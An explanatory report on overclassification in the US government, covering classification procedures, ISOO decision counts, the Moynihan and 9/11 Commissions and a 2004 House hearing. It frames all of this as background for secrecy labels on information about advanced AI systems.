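# Overclassification in the United States and what it predicts for secrecy labels in AI oversight

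## How information becomes classified and why the excess is hard to measure

Overclassification means marking government information secret when it does not meet the standard for secrecy, or marking it at too high a level or for too long. Official reviews of the US system have criticized it since the 1950s. Governments and companies now put secrecy labels on information about advanced AI systems. The question is whether the people who apply those labels face the same incentives that led to overclassification in the US system, and where the comparison fails.

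### From one decision to thousands of documents

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that most classification rules come from presidential orders, though Congress has legislated on parts of the system. Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, sets three levels, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives the test for each. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order gives no way to measure these degrees of damage, so classification depends heavily on the judgement of the official applying the test.

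Suppose the government is deciding whether to classify the distance at which a new naval radar can detect an incoming aircraft. The first decision belongs to an original classification authority, an official with written authority to create new secrets. (There were 1,867 in 2017, fewer than half as many as in 2001.) This official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, give a reason that falls within the order's permitted categories, and set a classification level and a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If the official classifies the distance as Secret for 25 years, that decision is original classification, and no later step in the chain creates a new secret.

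The decision then goes into a classification guide, a document listing which facts about a programme are secret, at what level and for how long. Agencies had 2,154 active guides after a government-wide review in 2017, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Their quality varies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite imagery, merged its guides into one, with statements explaining why an item needs protection, what harm disclosure could do, and how to discuss the subject in unclassified terms. Users of vaguer guides have to work these things out themselves.

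Everything after that is derivative classification. An engineer mentions the radar's range in a test report and marks the paragraph Secret because the guide requires it. A budget analyst copies the paragraph into a briefing and cites the test report as the source. A colleague forwards the briefing by email with a comment, and the email carries the same marking. These people need a clearance and a job that requires them to restate the information, but they don't need written authority to classify. None of them decides afresh whether the range is sensitive. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004*, one original decision can lead to hundreds or thousands of derivative ones. The report puts the derivative share of all decisions at 92 percent, although its own counts give nearly 98 percent.

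Mistakes can enter at either end of this chain. If the official was wrong about the radar, people who follow the rules will repeat the mistake in every later document. Someone can also stretch a loosely worded guide to cover a paragraph about the radar's paint, even if the official's decision was right.

### Oversight, and how outsiders ask for records

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is part of the National Archives and takes its policy guidance from the President's national security adviser. Since 1978 it has overseen classification across the executive branch. It issues binding directives, examines classification guides, inspects agencies and reports to the President every year. ISOO inspects few agencies. In fiscal year 2016 it reviewed four agencies' programmes and followed up on five earlier reviews, according to its *Report to the President* for that year. Otherwise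 agencies inspect themselves and send ISOO the results.

Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which has nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified records, on two conditions quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*: the criteria of an executive order must authorise the secrecy, and the record must "in fact" be properly classified under that order. So a stamp alone is not enough in law, though judges usually defer to an agency's account of the likely damage. Three other exemptions matter for AI records:

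- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government has obtained from a company or other outside party.
- Exemption 5 covers internal drafts, advice and legal communications that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit.

Someone who wants a particular classified document can instead request a mandatory declassification review. The requester can appeal as far as the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies.

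### Three kinds of label on AI information

AI information can be formally classified through the process just described. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI cybersecurity and the secure deployment of frontier models, the most capable systems (Edwards 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*). Under the order, a classified test sets the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

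Agencies can also restrict access to unclassified records. An agency can mark a document as Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. Or it can leave a record unmarked and withhold it under FOIA Exemption 3, 4 or 5 when somebody requests it.

A company can also apply a secrecy label, either by redacting passages in a safety document that the law requires it to publish or by telling a regulator that information it has submitted is a trade secret.

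Only formal classification requires a judgment that disclosure could damage national security. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) needs an existing rule that calls for protecting it, and a trade secret claim depends on the commercial value of keeping the information from competitors. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification and the CUI programme, but it has no authority over what an AI developer removes from its own published documents.

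### What the counts show

For nearly four decades, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published yearly counts of classification decisions, which agencies supplied on a standard form, the SF 311. According to the U.S. Army's *Agency Security Classified Management Program Data*, agencies used the form to report the number of original and derivative decisions, officials with original classification authority, classification guides and pages declassified, among other things. The 2001 figures below come from ISOO's *2001 Report to the President* (2002). The 2014 figures come from a National Archives release reproduced by Price (2015) in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*, and the rest come from ISOO's reports for those years. The last column is calculated by division.

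| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 260,678 | 32,760,209 | 126 |
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15,294,087 | 44 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77,515,636 | 1,656 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 1,407 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | about 49.4 million | 845 |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the government created 85 percent fewer new secrets in 2016 than in 2001 and repeated its secrets 69 percent more often. The claim about repetition, which is called derivative classification, is very weak.

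By 2001, email had already made counts of derivative classification less reliable. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) warned in its *2000 Report to the President* (2001) that the move from paper to electronic work was making old sampling systems obsolete. Derivative counts had risen 189 percent in one year and another 44 percent in the next. ISOO attributed this to email and the lack of a common sampling method, not to new programmes. It asked whether agencies were counting a classified message sent to 100 people once or 100 times, and whether some were counting unclassified messages merely because they travelled over a secure system.

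ISOO announced a study of the problem, and that study is probably why the numbers later changed. The first published total for 2001 was 33.0 million original and derivative decisions, but a chart in ISOO's 2004 report shows fewer than 12 million for the same year. The drop of more than 21 million did not come from declassification.

Later changes in the counts are no easier to interpret. Derivative classification decisions fell by 32 percent in 2015, which the acting director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) presented to the President as good news. ISOO's *2015 Report to the President* attributes the drop to lower numbers from several agencies but doesn't explain why those numbers fell. Two years later, ISOO conceded that agencies' estimates were becoming harder to verify.

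Counts of original classification decisions are more reliable, because fewer people make these decisions and agencies track them more closely. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group that has long followed government secrecy, warned that the totals combine dozens of agency estimates made with inconsistent methods and count a momentous secret the same as a trivial one. It still thought the record low of 2016 probably reflected a real decline, assuming the errors had stayed roughly constant. That seems fair, but original decisions also become rarer when existing classification guides already cover the subjects involved, in which case the number of secret subjects may not have shrunk at all.

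The 2017 figures were the last. On 21 September 2018 ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the SF 311 and the companion form on costs. His memo, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018), describes the suspension as the first step in a multiyear effort to find more accurate measures. ISOO released its next annual report in August 2019 (Information Security Oversight Office, 2019). The report had 12 pages, down from 69 the year before, according to *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (Unredacted, 2019), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records. It left out the decision counts and the cost estimates, which had reached $18.39 billion for 2017.

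In his covering letter to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2018 Report to the President*, Bradley explained why the office had dropped its counts of classification decisions. After his office analysed the agencies' data, he concluded that it needed uniform, accurate collection methods suited to digital work. A replacement questionnaire was due in 2020, but Bradley (2020), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) Annual Reporting Requirements*, postponed it for another year because of the pandemic and waived the old form again. The data chapter of the fiscal 2024 report covers spending, officials with original classification authority, declassification staff and controlled unclassified information, but not the number of classification decisions. Dropping bad numbers was defensible, but six years later nothing had replaced them.

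### Why a count is not an error rate

To measure overclassification, someone independent of the agency would have to draw a sample of its decisions and judge each one against the standard. Even a perfect count would not do this, because it records only that decisions took place. ISOO made this point in 2004, when critics were citing its rising totals as proof of excess. The country was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and building a new homeland security department, and there had been 89 named military operations in Iraq in about a year, each with plans that needed protection. ISOO argued that a rise in derivative decisions could even be a good sign if it meant that agencies were sharing intelligence they had once kept to themselves. Routine email can also inflate the total. At one agency that ISOO inspected in 2024, the "hundreds" of classified documents reported were mostly email replies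 and forwards.

Challenges and appeals look more promising, since someone re-examines the decision. Employees with access to classified information can formally dispute a marking. Agencies overturned the marking, wholly or partly, in 43 percent of such challenges in 2015, 17.5 percent in 2016 and 8 percent in 2017. But the challenges are too few (721 in 2017) and too unevenly distributed for this drop to show that classification became that much more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists noted that more than half of those in 2016 came from a single military command, US Pacific Command. In 2017, the six main intelligence agencies produced three in total.

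The appeals panel's record also varies widely. In 2004 it released at least some information from 26 percent of the documents it decided on. In 2017, according to Unredacted's summary, it upheld the agency in full only 7 percent of the time. ISOO attributed the low 2004 figure partly to the age of the documents, since newer ones fall under a broader standard for secrecy. Such results prove that some documents are wrongly marked and that people who look for these errors find them. But neither these results nor officials' estimates from experience, some of which run to half or more, can establish what share of tens of millions of classification decisions were wrong.

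### Four meanings of overclassification

Critics also use one word for four different faults, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The clearest form of overclassification is classifying information without any grounds. For example, a radar's paint may be marked Secret because it appears in the same file as the radar's range, even though nobody could describe any damage from disclosing it. The rules forbid this, and under them an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information should not classify it. Successful challenges to classification are the most direct evidence that information is classified without grounds.

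Information that deserves protection can also be classified at too high a level. In 2017 ISOO said the three classification levels were in practice two, because agencies have two grades each of clearance, computer security and physical safeguards. That year officials set 82 percent of original classification decisions at Secret and only 15 percent at Confidential. Some of the Secret information may have belonged at Confidential, but counts by level don't show which.

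Some secrecy was justified at first but has lasted too long. In 2004 original classifiers chose a term of ten years or less for 34 percent of their decisions, down from 52 percent the year before, and ISOO warned them against defaulting to 25 years. The share of decisions with a term of ten years or less was 15 percent in 2015 and 66 percent in 2017. Swings that large look more like the result of habit and instruction than of real differences in how quickly secrets go stale. In 2017 agencies also reviewed 83.0 million pages for automatic declassification and released 55 percent. ISOO thought the reviewers had probably applied their guidance correctly, but that the guidance itself allowed too little risk. If so, an audit that checked their work against the guidance would have found few errors.

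The hardest kind of overclassification to detect is secrecy that meets the legal standard but leaves the country worse off than if more people had the information. Officials may classify information that meets the standard but don't have to, and ISOO wrote in 2004 that classifying genuine national security information can sometimes "run counter to our national interest". Its military examples were that details hidden from an enemy may also stay hidden from friendly troops, who then fire on their own side, and that an official who has reason to doubt an informant may never learn that another agency relies on the same person. An objection to the secret threshold in Executive Order 14409 would most likely be of this kind, since a test of cyber capability has an obvious national security ground. Inspectors who check documents against the rules will not find this kind of excess, because it breaks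 no rule. Agencies can use a procedure called discretionary declassification when releasing information would serve the public more than continued secrecy, or when the information no longer needs protection and can come out early. In 2017 they used it to review 57,539 pages, less than 0.1% of all the pages they reviewed under their main declassification programmes.

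## The Moynihan Commission, 1997

Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy in April 1994. People usually call it the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York. Congress asked the twelve commissioners to find ways to classify less, so that real secrets would be better protected, and to review how the government grants security clearances. Only one earlier inquiry into secrecy, which reported in 1957, was also created by an act of Congress.

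*Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the commission's members and who chose them. President Clinton picked four, and the Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and Senate picked two each. Four were members of Congress, two from each party, and others included a journalist, a retired ambassador and an executive at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Some had run parts of the secrecy system. John Deutch was Director of Central Intelligence, and Martin Faga had headed the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites. Their experience makes the commission's criticism harder to dismiss as the complaint of outsiders.

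The commission met 13 times between January 1995 and December 1996. According to its *List of Commission Meetings and Programs*, they included two roundtables with defence contractors and one on public access at the National Archives. Staff interviewed officials across the government, and one commissioner went with them to two federal prisons to question convicted spies. Staff also read classified documents on site, including about 100 at the National Security Agency (NSA). The list includes no audit of a random sample of classification decisions, so the findings rest on what experienced people said, the documents staff happened to see, and ISOO's counts.

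The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) sent its unanimous report to the President and congressional leaders on 3 March 1997.

### Secrecy as regulation

The commission's central claim was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. The government has to publish ordinary regulations because they tell citizens how they must behave, but it can restrict what citizens may know without their finding out. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation. He took the underlying idea from the German sociologist Max Weber, who had argued eight decades earlier that bureaucracies normally operate in secret.

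Congress had gradually brought ordinary regulation under control. The Federal Register began publishing regulations in 1935, a 1946 law let citizens challenge them in court, and FOIA followed in 1966. Classification had no equivalent set of controls. Apart from nuclear information and intelligence "sources and methods", which have their own statutes, presidents had made the classification rules by executive order since 1951, and Congress had done little more than hold occasional hearings.

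In its opening chapter, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy reported that over fifty years a new executive order on classification had appeared nearly every time the White House changed parties, so officials who disliked one could wait for the next. Agencies never fully carried out President Carter's declassification rules before President Reagan cut them back. President Clinton's 1995 order abolished a marking that let the originating agency decide when to declassify a document, yet more than a year later nearly every NSA intelligence report that the commission's staff reviewed still carried it. The NSA was putting off the software change until it could make several at once. Agency representatives also wrote most of the orders, in private. One official who had worked on an order said that nobody inside the agencies had the job of arguing for reform.

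The commission concluded that the resulting system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". Agencies still held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old, and the commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes loyal officials leaking classified information almost routinely to win policy arguments. The commissioners thought both failures happened because people stop respecting a stamp that they see on everything. That explanation is plausible, and a Defense Department committee had made much the same complaint in 1956, but the evidence for it was mostly insiders' experience.

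Moynihan's best example concerned secrets that officials kept from each other. In the 1940s Army codebreakers began reading Soviet spy messages in a project called VENONA. They shared the results with the FBI from 1948, but the CIA heard nothing until 1952, and historians have found no firm evidence that anyone ever told President Truman. The Soviets learned of the project in 1948 from an American cipher clerk.

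### The figures

Most of the commission's numbers come from ISOO and describe 1990 to 1995. Derivative classification made up 94 percent of all decisions. The Defense Department accounted for 53 percent of classification and the CIA for 30 percent. Fewer than 5,400 people could create a new secret, but an ISOO official estimated that about three million could mark a document as classified, two million in government and one million in industry. The three million figure covers nearly everyone with a security clearance, whether or not they ever marked anything.

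Moynihan pointed out that in 1995 the government made 21,871 original Top Secret decisions and 374,244 derivative ones. He asked whether it could really have created some 400,000 secrets in a year, any one of which would cause exceptionally grave damage if disclosed. But derivative decisions reuse information that is already classified, so at most around 22,000 of the secrets were new, which is still a lot.

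The commission also estimated that government and industry spent more than $5.6 billion in 1995 on protecting classified information. Agencies reported about $2.7 billion of this, and a sample of 23 companies produced an industry estimate of more than $2.9 billion. Both halves are shaky:

- The CIA's costs are missing, because the agency would not give them in unclassified form.
- The government survey left out counterintelligence and the protection of sensitive unclassified information.
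- An industry association had extrapolated from fourteen firms in 1989 and reached $13.8 billion, nearly five times the later industry figure.

The total also excludes what the commission called intangible costs, such as decisions officials make without information that someone else holds. It covers the protection of all classified information, whether or not the classification was justified, so it doesn't separate out the money that overclassification wastes.

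### Finding excess in a record low year

Agencies reported roughly 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995, the fewest since the Information Security Oversight Office began counting in 1979. The commissioners welcomed the decline but still concluded, in the chapter *Rethinking Classification*, that the government was classifying more than national security required.

The count was as rough as ISOO's later ones and no more useful for estimating how many decisions were wrong. One decision could cover a single page or several hundred. The commission's staff repeatedly found decisions that looked wrong. An intelligence agency had marked a memo about its "family day" Confidential because its signer was under cover, although it could have just left out the name. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word. When staff asked why certain briefing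 slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

These anecdotes can't establish a rate of overclassification, and the commission declined to offer one. The estimates it collected varied widely. In 1992, ISOO reported that of nearly 11,000 documents it had reviewed, 1.5 percent should not have been classified and another 1.7 percent were questionable. Its director told the commission's staff in 1996 that unnecessary classification was 5 to 10 percent "at most". The Defense Department's inspector general found the department's process fundamentally sound. By contrast, Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets, and House staff in 1985 proposed a system under which about nine-tenths of classified material would no longer qualify.

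Part of this gap exists because ISOO's reviewers checked documents against the existing rules, while the House staff asked what would remain secret under stricter ones. Both could be right if most classification complied with rules that allowed far too much secrecy.

The record low didn't last. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Government Secrecy Act of 1997* (1998), a report on the bill that followed the commission's work, cites ISOO's finding that classification decisions rose 62 percent in 1996. The way agencies produced these counts may explain some of this rise, as well as some of the earlier fall.

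### Why officials classified too much

The commission blamed habit first. Officials often classified whatever fell into an eligible category without considering whether its release would cause damage. Reagan's order had told them to do roughly that for more than a decade, by directing that eligible and damaging information "shall be classified". Clinton's order changed this to "may" and added that officials should not classify when they had significant doubt. But an official could still satisfy the order by citing just a category as the reason.

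The seven categories of classifiable information in Clinton's order excluded very little. One of the order's drafters admitted that a person would have to be "unimaginative" not to fit a piece of information into one of them. No statute or order defined an intelligence "source" or "method", and agencies sometimes stretched the terms to cover newspapers and public broadcasts, reasoning that an analyst's reading list reveals how the analyst works.

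Derivative classifiers had even less reason to think carefully. Most agencies didn't require them to put their names on what they marked, so nobody could trace a bad decision to the person who made it. Few had formal training, and many didn't realise that they were classifying at all. They were supposed to follow classification guides, but there were thousands of these across the government, many of them hundreds of pages long. Guides from different offices contradicted each other, and some were so outdated that they listed published facts as secret.

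Some officials classified information they knew didn't qualify. They told the commission they did it because they didn't trust other agencies to protect unclassified material, which carried any of more than 50 markings. Others could gain directly from secrecy, since controlling information brings power inside a bureaucracy and limits scrutiny from critics.

Very little discouraged overclassification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) did not inspect any agency's classified documents on site between 1994 and late 1996, and it had only once sent an agency a formal report on abuse of classification. Its director described the job as "overseeing agency oversight". The commission found that agencies rarely treated reducing classification as a priority, and that Congress had almost never checked whether they were following the executive orders on classification.

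### Why the commission doubted the obvious fixes

Reformers had long wanted fewer classification levels. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, a review body for defence and intelligence, had proposed replacing the three levels with one. The Moynihan Commission found no evidence that this would reduce the amount of classification. Officials pick a level only after deciding to classify, so merging levels changes how people store secrets without reducing their number. The Joint Security Commission had mainly wanted to simplify the system and cut costs, and its single level still came with two degrees of physical protection. An early draft of Clinton's order abolished only the Confidential level, but the drafters restored it, partly because the armed services would have had to replace their safes to store the same papers as Secret.

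Narrower categories had a poor record too. Carter's order introduced a list of categories in 1978, which people at the time saw as a possible way to reduce classification, and later orders barely changed what was eligible. When the drafters of Clinton's order tried to narrow the list, the agencies couldn't agree on how. The commission still suggested tighter categories. Information about foreign relations, for example, would qualify only if disclosing it would impair foreign policy. The commission conceded that people determined to classify would find a way around the new categories, and hoped only that the wording would make others think harder.

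The commission therefore concentrated on the initial decision to classify. The National Security Council had set a small precedent. Its email system required staff to certify whether a message needed classification before they could send it. A former official said this had contributed to a recent fall in classification there.

### The recommendations, and Combest's reservations

The commission made 16 recommendations, several of them about clearances, polygraphs and computer security. Its main proposal on classification was a statute that would let officials classify information only if they could demonstrate a need to protect it, and would require them to weigh that need against the benefit of disclosure. Secrecy would end after 10 years unless the agency certified that the information still needed protection. All information would be released after 30 years unless release would demonstrably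 harm an individual or ongoing government activities. A National Declassification Center, probably in the National Archives, would coordinate declassification using guidance from the agencies.

Other proposals needed only executive action. Original classifiers would write a detailed justification for each decision, as the CIA and the Energy Department already required without significant trouble. Derivative classifiers would identify themselves on their documents, a rule that four agencies already had. Everyone who classified information would be accountable for it in performance reviews. A single office, independent of the agencies that classify, would set classification policy and have the power to enforce it.

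The vice chairman, Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas, signed the report but expressed reservations in his *Vice Chairman's Foreword*. He agreed that the government classified too much for too long. But if the system had to lean one way, he wanted it to "err on the side of secrecy", and he thought the report might favor openness too much. His most specific worry was the bulk release of old records. A hostile intelligence service could sift through many individually harmless papers and work out how the United States gathers information, or even who had supplied it. He also doubted that taxpayers would gain much from the expense, and preferred to declassify records on subjects of public or historical importance first.

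The two men differed most over what a law could do. Moynihan believed that a culture of openness would never develop until a statute restrained the culture of secrecy, though like Combest he thought the law would fail without people in government who believed in it. Combest supported many of the statutory proposals but warned that Congress might weaken them, and that a weak law could be worse than none because it would make the problem look solved. He still helped introduce the bill in the House, and he told a Senate committee that the recommendations struck "a proper balance" (Combest, 1997, *Statement by Vice Chairman Larry Combest*).

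### How the Government Secrecy Act failed

The four members of Congress on the commission introduced the Government Secrecy Act on 7 May 1997. The Senate's majority and minority leaders both cosponsored it, and in June 1998 the Committee on Governmental Affairs approved an amended version without dissent. Under that version, officials could classify information only if the harm to national security outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

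The committee barred direct lawsuits over most of the new procedures, but accepted in its report that when somebody requested a classified record under FOIA, a judge could review whether officials had applied the balancing test properly. On 17 September 1998 Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wrote to Representative Lee Hamilton, one of the sponsors. Berger (1998) argued that such review could encourage judges to intrude on the President's constitutional authority, and that the test "must be eliminated". He also called the 10-year limit unworkable, because more than half of new secrets were classified for longer than that and each would need a certificate. He wrote that requiring detailed written reasons for every decision would add paperwork without any assurance of better decisions, although he accepted the requirement for decisions that went into classification guides.

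Three advocates of openness, from the Center for National Security Studies, the Federation of American Scientists and the National Security Archive, replied that no court would ever release a secret over the President's objection. They thought the prospect of court review mattered because it made mid-level officials follow the rules. They pointed out that the CIA had released the total intelligence budget in 1997 only when it had to defend the secrecy in court.

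Their argument about effects is the stronger one, though it doesn't settle Berger's constitutional point. Without the balancing test, there was little reason to pass the bill. The Federation of American Scientists observed that, apart from that test, the original version largely duplicated Clinton's existing order. Hamilton said dropping the test would gut the bill, and that without the administration's support, secrecy reform was dead in that Congress.

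In *Government Secrecy Reform Act*, a Senate speech of 8 October, Moynihan (1998) blamed the administration for part of the delay. He complained that its formal response had come late and contained a new demand, although its witnesses had criticised the balancing test at a hearing in March. The Senate Intelligence Committee never took up the bill. Moynihan hoped to pass it early in the next Congress, but it never became law.

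### What survived

Some of the commission's ideas came back in President Obama's Executive Order 13526. The table compares the main recommendations with the bill, as Relyea and the Senate committee described it, and with that order.

| Recommendation | Government Secrecy Act | Executive Order 13526 |
|---|---|---|
| Put classification under a statute | Yes | No |
| Weigh public benefit against harm before classifying | Yes | No, the test is still damage to national security |
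| Write detailed reasons | Yes | A concise reason, which can cite a category |
| Name derivative classifiers | Original version only | Yes, by name and position or a personal identifier |
| Limits of 10 and 30 years | Committee version: reviews at 10 and 25 years, with exceptions | 10 years by default but up to 25; automatic declassification at 25, with exemptions |
| National Declassification Center | In the original version | Yes, in the National Archives |
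| One independent oversight office with power to enforce | Committee version: a stronger ISOO in the President's executive office | ISOO stays in the National Archives, under policy guidance from the national security adviser |

The order also made training compulsory for derivative classifiers. Even so, Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious Classification System*, told Congress that most of what the commission recommended had never happened. Blanton was hardly neutral, having spoken at the commission's public roundtable and signed the advocates' letter in 1998, and he gave too little credit to the declassification centre and the naming rule. But he was right about the proposals that would have taken the final decision on secrecy away from the executive branch. Presidents adopted changes they could make, and later undo,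 by executive order.

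## The 9/11 Commission, 2004

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission, began work in 2002 under Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey. Its job was to explain how al Qaeda had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it came to the subject of secrecy because it kept finding that one agency had held a fact that another needed. Its report of July 2004 therefore deals mainly with secrecy between agencies, whereas the Moynihan Commission had mostly examined what the government was keeping from its citizens.

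### What the agencies knew about two hijackers

American agencies had come across two of the nineteen hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, more than a year and a half before the attacks. In late 1999 the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, analysed traffic associated with men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials suspected a terrorist cell but had little beyond first names. According to the 9/11 Commission, the NSA's database held enough to suggest Nawaf's surname. With that, the State Department would have found his US visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and at almost the same time. But the NSA thought its job was to answer requests from agencies such as the CIA, and none asked it to search. The fault was agency habit, since no secrecy rule stopped the NSA from searching its own files.

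In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of al Qaeda suspects in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. In March it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist or alert the FBI at the time. A year later, a source who worked with both agencies identified another man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. The FBI agent on the scene did not understand the source's languages, and the CIA recorded the identification only in internal reports that FBI investigators could not see. This failure was mostly due to compartmentation, although the CIA officer may also have missed the significance of the identification.

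Several of these barriers affected a single meeting on 11 June 2001. An FBI analyst and a CIA analyst, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Jane" and "Dave", went to New York to show photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she didn't share them. Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad, but nobody asked him what he knew and he didn't volunteer it. He later told investigators that a CIA analyst had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane was following a legal limit on sharing, and Dave the CIA's practice of treating information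 as its own. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

The FBI did not start looking for him until late August. One of the Cole investigators asked to join the search, but Jane told the investigator that "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, barred him from taking part. She had apparently misunderstood those rules. The commission found that the investigator could have searched under the existing Cole case, and that the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The search was assigned to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to act on this one.

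The intercepts and the source in these episodes were real secrets, and the damage came from restrictions and habits that kept them from other investigators. The commission did not find that anyone in these episodes had classified a harmless fact. The clearest case of security clearances blocking access comes from the Pentagon. An officer there told the commission that papers on al Qaeda arrived in a red ziplock package, and that many generals and admirals never had the clearances to read them.

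Better information sharing might not have prevented the attacks. The commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when operatives could not enter the country. It thought that detaining them could have derailed the plot, but that finding them in late August would have taken luck as well as skill.

The commission also described a few weeks when information sharing worked. In December 1999, after arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border, terrorism reports reached local police departments and airport managers who had not seen such information before. The same executive order governed classification then and in the summer of 2001, but in 1999 the public was alarmed about the millennium and news coverage was heavy. The formal rules therefore cannot fully explain the later failure to share information.

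### The case against "need to know"

Under the "need to know" principle, people with a security clearance may see a secret only if they also show that their work requires it. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on reorganising the government, objected that the principle assumes both that an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information and that the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider access. The commission thought both assumptions belonged to the Cold War. The Cole investigators' experience shows the problem with the first, since they could hardly request a cable about Hazmi's flight without knowing it existed.

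The chapter also explains why officials withhold information they could share. Someone who shares too much risks prosecution, a lawsuit or discipline, while someone who shares too little faces no punishment. Nobody is held responsible for the long-term harm of overclassification. The commission concluded that security requirements "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation of information among agencies". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, described the same incentive at a public meeting in January 2026. She said she was trained to overclassify when in doubt, because "you never want to be the gal who underclassifies", ClearanceJobs reported.

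This account of the incentives is persuasive and fits what officials had told Moynihan's staff. But the commission offered no count or sample of wrongly classified documents, and its cases are much better evidence of compartmentation than of overclassification.

The commission wanted agencies to reward sharing, and it proposed a way to share safely. Analysts writing an intelligence report would separate the facts from the sources and methods, and would start with the most shareable version that was still meaningful. Anyone who needed more could query the network, which would grant or refuse access under set rules and record who had looked. Each agency would keep its own database, but officials at other agencies could search it. The design came largely from a task force assembled by the Markle Foundation.

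An edited version of the CIA's reports on Khallad could have named him without exposing the source. Such editing would have helped Jane less, because the warning on the NSA reports restricted who could read the contents at all. That problem needed clearer legal rules, which the commission also asked for.

### Publishing the intelligence budget

Sharing information among agencies does not make it public. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, worried that as barriers between agencies came down, new ones would go up between the government and the public. The commission did see value in publicity, and thought that news of the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al Qaeda associate taking flying lessons in Minnesota, might have derailed the plot.

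The commission's most specific proposal for public disclosure was that Congress pass a separate appropriations act for intelligence and publish the overall total and the amount for each agency, while keeping the details classified. Congress hid most intelligence spending inside the Defense Department's budget. Opponents argued that enemies could learn about American capabilities by tracking the total. The commission replied that the total by itself reveals little about sources and methods, and that without even broad figures it is hard to judge priorities or hold anyone accountable.

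In the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*, Aftergood called the proposal a test of whether policymakers meant to change anything. The CIA had released two recent budget totals but still refused to release figures from 50 years earlier, which is hard to defend on security grounds. Aftergood also thought a narrow goal had a better chance than Moynihan's broad programme. In 2007 Congress required the government to publish the budget total, but not the amounts for individual agencies.

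### The hearing of 24 August 2004

A month after the report came out, a House subcommittee questioned four witnesses about overclassification (transcript in House Committee on Government Reform, *Too Many Secrets*, 2005). The chairman, Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, said that some people thought 10 percent of secrets should never have been classified and others thought 90 percent. He asked each witness which figure was closer.

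| Speaker | Estimate of overclassification | How the speaker reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Shays | Closer to 90 percent than 10 | Documents and briefings he had seen in 17 years in Congress |
| William Crowell, Markle task force and former NSA deputy director | Weapons and technology: about 10 percent at first, nearer 90 percent with age. Sources and methods: about 20 percent at first, rising with age. Analysts' conclusions: heavy, but no figure | Personal judgement from his career |
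| Carol Haave, the Pentagon's senior official for information security | "50/50" | A figure she offered when Shays pressed her, after first saying she didn't know |
| William Leonard, director of ISOO | Over 50 percent | Cases before the classification appeals panel, and 30 years in security work |
| Steven Aftergood | None | He said his access to classified information was too limited |

The witnesses estimated different things. Haave talked mostly about military plans that are sensitive before an operation and harmless afterwards. Crowell separated new secrets from old ones. Leonard included information that met the legal standard for classification but whose secrecy, in his view, did the country more harm than good. He said blatant violations of the rules were also increasing but gave no separate figure for them.

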